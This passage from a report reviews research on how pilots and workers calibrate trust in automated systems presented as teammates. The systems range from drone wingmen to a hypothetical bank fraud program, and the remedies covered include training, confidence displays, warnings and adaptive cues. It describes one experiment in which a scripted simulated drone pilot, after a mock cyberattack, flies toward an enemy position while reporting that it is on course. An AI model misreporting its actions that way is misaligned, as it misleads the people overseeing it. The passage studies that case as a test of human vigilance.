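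Taylor's team also tested displays that showed pilots how the fight was going and what the aircraft was about to do. Pilots found it useful to see whether they were attacking or defending, though some wanted this indicator only when they were on the defensive. An estimate of the chance of winning was hard to calculate and would have to be reliable to be useful. Taylor reported no figures for trust.

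*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes a more recent flight experiment, which tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention. Pilots did combat-related tasks during real aerial manoeuvres while autonomous software appeared to be flying the aircraft, though its control was simulated. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and heads, and measured their workload, performance and trust.

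With the attention system, pilots performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. This is encouraging because it suggests that cockpit design can make it less tiring for pilots to trust the software. But better performance on the other tasks doesn't show whether they would have caught a dangerous software mistake.

These experiments are limited evidence about wingmen because they involve a pilot inside the aircraft that the software is flying. That pilot could die if the software makes a bad turn, while a mistake by a distant drone may destroy only the drone. The pilot can also feel every manoeuvre and take the controls at once. The findings about gaze and workload may carry over to a pilot watching drones on a tablet, but someone would have to test that.

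### What the name itself might add

None of these experiments presented the same drone to some pilots as a wingman and to others as a tool. Lyons's simulator study came closest. It gave the drones different kinds of names and hinted that their abilities differed, to see whether this would help pilots judge them separately. This made no detectable difference to the pilots' attitudes or behaviour, but only 13 people took part. Lyons told Dolan that he was surprised, but that the missions might not have given pilots enough reason to care about the differences between the drones.

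Researchers have found that trust follows the accuracy of the drones' advice, that unreliable drones increase workload, and that help with dividing attention can raise trust. Jbeily, an experienced instructor, believes that live flying builds trust. The 2018 survey gives this view some support, since pilots trusted familiar human wingmen more, but it asked about imagined people, not drones. Any claim that the word "wingman" changes what pilots do is an inference.

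The word "wingman" plausibly helps, because it sets a demanding standard that pilots understand. Jbeily describes that standard mostly in terms of behaviour that engineers can build and test, such as responding consistently and recording the drone's reasons so that a pilot can debrief it. A wingman is also subordinate to a leader, so the word doesn't suggest that the drone should be in charge. Fighter pilots know that trust in a new wingman takes time, so the word may be less likely to mislead them than the general public.

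The argument against calling a drone a "wingman" is that pilots can give it the trust they have in human wingmen before it has proved reliable. Pilots can also accept a machine that has proved reliable without team language. The F-16's automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground takes control when it detects that the aircraft is about to crash. Pilots came to trust it as a safety device, though its name doesn't suggest a teammate. This example can't show how pilots would have responded to another name, but it is evidence against the claim that they must see a machine as a partner before they will rely on it.

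An experiment could settle some of this. Researchers could use the simulator and missions from Scielzo and Lin's study, tell half of the pilots that the drones were "wingmen" and the other half that they were "remote sensors and weapons", and keep everything else the same. They would count how many correct and incorrect recommendations each group accepted, and how often pilots checked the individual drones' readings. The main obstacle is the number of pilots:

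pilots needed per group ≈ 16 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²

The researchers would need about 64 pilots in each group to reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation, and nearly 800 in each to detect a difference of a seventh of a standard deviation.

A questionnaire like the IIHS survey of drivers would be cheaper. Researchers could give pilots one of the two descriptions and ask whether the drone would warn them of a threat they had missed, or what it would do if the link failed. They would need about 165 pilots per description to detect a gap of 15 percentage points, the same as the gap between "Autopilot" and the next name in the IIHS survey. The squadrons that will fly the first CCAs could answer the questionnaire before the aircraft arrive and again after a few months of flying with them.

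## What keeps reliance calibrated when a machine is presented as a partner?

A bank that has presented its fraud-detection program to clerks as a teammate named Sam can still change how they use it. It can train them, show them the program's confidence level for each recommendation, warn them about its mistakes, offer extra help when their trust looks too high or too low, or describe the program differently. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, but mainly on systems that were not presented as teammates. A good remedy leads people to accept wrong advice less often without rejecting much more of the right advice, and many of those tested do not meet this standard.

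### Training for the machine's failures

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested two kinds of training with a machine presented as a teammate. In each of 30 teams, two participants and a "synthetic teammate" used a simulated drone to photograph ground targets. One participant planned the route, the other took the photographs, and the synthetic teammate flew the drone. Participants believed this pilot was a computer program with limited language skills, but it was a member of the research team following a script in another room.

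After training, each team flew five 40-minute missions. From the second mission on, equipment failed or the pilot made mistakes. In one mission, the pilot kept asking for information it already had. In another, after a simulated cyberattack, it headed for an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. Teams had several minutes to notice each mistake and get the mission back on track.

Ten teams had ordinary training. Ten had coordination training, in which the pilot set an example during a practice mission by sending or requesting important information after 20 seconds instead of 60. The remaining ten had trust-calibration training. They saw slides that described the pilot as "still in development" and prone to malfunctions, with instructions to be persistent with it. During practice the pilot answered late, and a researcher prompted the teams to resend their message.

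Teams with coordination training overcame more of the pilot's mistakes than teams with ordinary training (p = .024). They also volunteered more information and photographed targets more efficiently. Trust-calibration training had no detectable effect on performance, but it kept one measure of trust steady. After the last mission, these teams agreed more strongly than the others with the statement "I trusted the pilot". Scores on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill showed no such difference.

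The steadier trust makes sense if errors reduce trust by disappointing people, because these teams already expected errors. But they could do little with what they knew about the pilot's weaknesses. Only the pilot could fly the drone, so, as Johnson and colleagues point out, participants had to rely on it or give up. Bank clerks can overrule Sam, so the same training might help them more.

The evidence for coordination training is encouraging but limited. Each group of ten teams encountered only 30 of the pilot's mistakes in total. The researchers had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures, where it made no difference, and trust-calibration training to help with the pilot's mistakes. The efficiency analysis also appears to treat each target as independent evidence, although every team photographed dozens of them. Still, the idea is easy to copy. Each morning, a bank's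 program could list the data it has received and request anything missing, so that clerks get used to checking.

### Showing how sure the machine is

Training can teach clerks roughly when a program fails, but they still have to judge each recommendation, and the program's overall reliability doesn't help because it is the same for every payment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that changes from case to case. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with an aid that helped them detect ice on the aircraft and respond to it. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its current confidence. The pilots with the changing display had fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more willing to reverse their first response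 when it wasn't working.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a side effect of the display. Pilots commonly said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice, so they rejected it even when it was right. But such advice can still be better than a person's own judgment. For example, a clerk who would be right on 55% of a difficult group of payments should follow a program that is right on 60% of them.

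Tatasciore and colleagues tested 131 students, who chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid called the Recommender was right 75% of the time. For about half of the students, it also labeled its advice "highly confident", which they knew meant 90% sure, or "somewhat confident", which meant 60%.

The students did use these labels. When the Recommender was somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of its right recommendations and 26% of its wrong ones. When it was highly confident, they accepted 91% and 36%. But overall they were no better at telling right advice from wrong than students who saw no labels, choosing correctly about 85% of the time compared with 84%.

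However, the task left little room for improvement. During practice, before they had the Recommender, students chose correctly about 83% of the time. A student who followed every highly confident recommendation and worked out the rest alone would therefore have been right on about 86% or 87% of missions. Confidence labels help more when the aid and the person are good at different cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores changed what people accepted but did not improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

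Confidence labels must also be accurate. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an online experiment in which one version of an AI was overconfident. The best strategy was to accept its judgement only when it was more than about 75% sure, instead of 50%. Participants had to discover this for themselves. Language models make this harder because they often sound certain whether or not they are right.

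A confidence display can also have drawbacks when it works as intended. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), users of a breast cancer aid trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer to make diagnoses when it showed low confidence. The extra time is worthwhile if the aid is often wrong in those cases.

Showing how an aid reached its advice may help more than showing its confidence. When the Recommender displayed its calculations, students accepted 91% of its right recommendations instead of 86%, decided faster and found the work easier. But they accepted more than a quarter of its wrong recommendations with or without the calculations, so the display reduced underreliance but not overreliance. In the trivia tournaments, Gor and colleagues found that the AIs' stated confidence only weakly predicted whether players switched answers, while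 explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question raised appropriate switching by 12%.

### Warnings that cut good advice too

A bank could remind the clerks that Sam makes mistakes. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a reminder like this with two other ways of making people more careful. They recruited 400 people to answer two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from a language model, and answered again. The researchers supplied good and bad advice equally often.

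One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a fixed reminder to verify it. A third saw the model's low-confidence words shaded red. The fourth saw the model's reasoning without its final answer and had to work out the recommendation.

The table shows how often participants switched to the model's answer on the logic questions when their first answer was different. The last two columns apply these rates to 100 payments on which a bank clerk and a program disagree, so one of them must be right.

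| Advice shown with | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct payments if the program is right on 50 | Correct payments if the program is right on 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 66% | 56% | 55.0 | 63.8 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 63.5 | 69.5 |
| Unsure words shaded | 52% | 38% | 57.0 | 53.0 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 60.5 | 58.5 |

All three changes reduced the acceptance of wrong advice, but shading and leaving out the answer also seem to have reduced the acceptance of right advice. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the program is right when the two disagree (*p*). A warning of this kind helps if:

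(1 − *p*) × fall in wrong advice accepted > *p* × fall in right advice accepted

Shading reduced how often people followed right advice by 14 points and wrong advice by 18 points, so it helps only if the AI is right in fewer than about 56% of disagreements. Leaving out the answer helps only if the AI is right in fewer than about 70%. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements. At that rate, shading would do slight harm and leaving out the answer would help slightly.

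Bo and colleagues judged the interventions by dividing the share of right advice accepted by the share of wrong advice accepted. This ratio can be misleading on its own. Shading raised it from 1.17 to 1.35, though chance could explain the change. But the table shows that, with the same acceptance rates, a bank would lose about 11 correct decisions in every 100 disagreements if its program were right on 90 of them.

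The reminder improved the ratio significantly, to 1.62, but only on the logic questions. This was the only significant improvement in twelve tests (p = .04), so it may be due to chance. On the jars, no intervention improved the ratio. Leaving out the answer made people less likely to move towards the advice at all, whether it would have helped them (67%, down from 91%) or not (57%, down from 85%).

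The interventions had other drawbacks. People who saw the shading rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and people spent far longer on the advice when it left out the answer. On the logic questions, participants also gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the model than after right ones. Because everyone answered before seeing the advice, the results may differ for clerks who see the program's recommendation straight away.

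In a randomised trial, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026). Their review found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies it covered. One reason may be that overreliance is usually unintentional (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). People who don't realise they are relying too much may agree with the warning and keep doing so.

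Specific information seems to work better than a general warning. Blanchard and colleagues cite research by Cabrera and others in which people were better at detecting an AI's errors, in three kinds of task, when they were told where it tends to fail. People also relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources, probably because the answers were easier to check, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. The bank would therefore do better to tell clerks that Sam can't recognise a forged invoice, and to link each recommendation to the records behind it, than to add "Sam can make mistakes" to every screen.

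The reviewers also warn that an organisation's marketing can undo its disclaimers. A manager who calls Sam a trusted colleague and then mentions its limits has the same problem as the makers of the AutonoDrive video, whose viewers still overestimated the car.

### Help that depends on the user's trust

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) warns that people may also stop noticing AI disclaimers that never change. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) reports that people in an experiment by Okamura and Yamada kept overrelying on a system even though its reliability was displayed throughout. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, the two researchers propose detecting when trust is poorly calibrated and giving people a cue only then. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* cites their results as evidence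 that this may work better than a constant display.

Srinivasan and Thomason asked laypeople and doctors to rate their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after every problem, and used the ratings to decide what the AI would show next. If trust was 4 or lower, the AI added a short explanation of why its answer might be right. If trust was 9 or 10, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. People in the comparison groups saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

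When trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced the rejection of right advice by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. When trust was high, the counterarguments reduced the acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23%. Total inappropriate reliance, the sum of the two error rates, fell by 9% to 38% at low trust and by 19% to 36% at high trust, and decisions became up to 20% more accurate. Each remedy therefore prevented more mistakes of one kind than it caused of the other.

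Timing seems to matter. Explanations that appeared on every problem helped less, and supporting explanations on every problem made the doctors' decisions worse. A ten-second pause before people could accept the advice also reduced overreliance when their trust was high. But when trust was low, a message falsely claiming that the AI was thinking did not make people more willing to accept good advice.

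In a final experiment, with 30 people in each group, a real language model replaced the simulated AI. At moments of low trust, people rejected 44% of the model's right answers when they had adaptive help and 65% when they didn't. At moments of high trust, they accepted 42% of its wrong answers with help and 56% without.

These are the most promising results of any remedy here, but the comparisons cover only moments when trust was already very high or very low. The help may have changed who reached those moments, so the groups may be less alike than random assignment would make them. The method also requires an estimate of how much people trust the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from the record of past answers, but their best estimate correlated only .51 with the trust people reported. Participants also learned the correct answer after every problem, which most bank clerks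 would not.

The researchers acknowledge that high trust is warranted when an AI is much more accurate than its user. Team language makes it harder to judge whether trust is warranted. If the name Sam raised a clerk's rating from 8 to 9, the program would start showing arguments against its own recommendations, even though its accuracy hadn't changed. That would help if the rating had been too high, but would be a nuisance if it had been too low. A supplier could also use the ratings to find hesitant customers and persuade them to rely more on the program, and the researchers warn against using the ratings to manipulate people.

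### Changing the description

The simplest change would be to stop calling the program a teammate. Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest "support" or "assistant", but nobody seems to have tested whether a milder word changes how people handle wrong advice. The effect may be small, since even the companion video barely changed how often people agreed with Theta. Bo and colleagues changed the advice itself, which cut the acceptance of wrong answers on the logic questions by 12 to 19 points. The label could matter more where the firm has made the AI's position official, as with ALEX-3.

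Describing accurately what the system does has better support, though only from the Cadillac experiment, in which drivers used the system more cautiously after a presentation that emphasised its limits. For fighter aircraft, *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* proposes displays that separate what the software infers, what it recommends, what the pilot authorises and what the system then does. This proposal still needs testing. A bank could follow it by telling clerks that Sam makes recommendations, that a clerk releases the payment, and that Sam never contacts customers or checks invoices.

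Clerks may also need to know whose interests the program serves. Lucas and colleagues describe how people usually trust each other first on evidence of ability and come to trust each other's goodwill only later. They recommend some caution about developers' intentions because workers tend to trust a machine's goodwill from the start. A supplier that earns a fee for every payment the program releases, for example, has a reason to make it approve payments too easily. Calling the program a "teammate" seems likely to discourage that caution.

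Another recommendation is to name the person who is responsible for the program's output. The law already tends to hold people and organisations responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible for the misleading information the chatbot gave. Blanchard and colleagues also cite courts that have penalised lawyers for filing citations invented by AI.

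Legal responsibility doesn't guarantee that anyone checks more carefully, and the public description of the accountability experiment in *The Teammate Trap* doesn't include results. Accountability could also have the same side effect as a warning. A clerk held accountable for every missed fraud might start holding payments that Sam had correctly cleared, so a bank that tries this should count both missed frauds and wrongly held payments.
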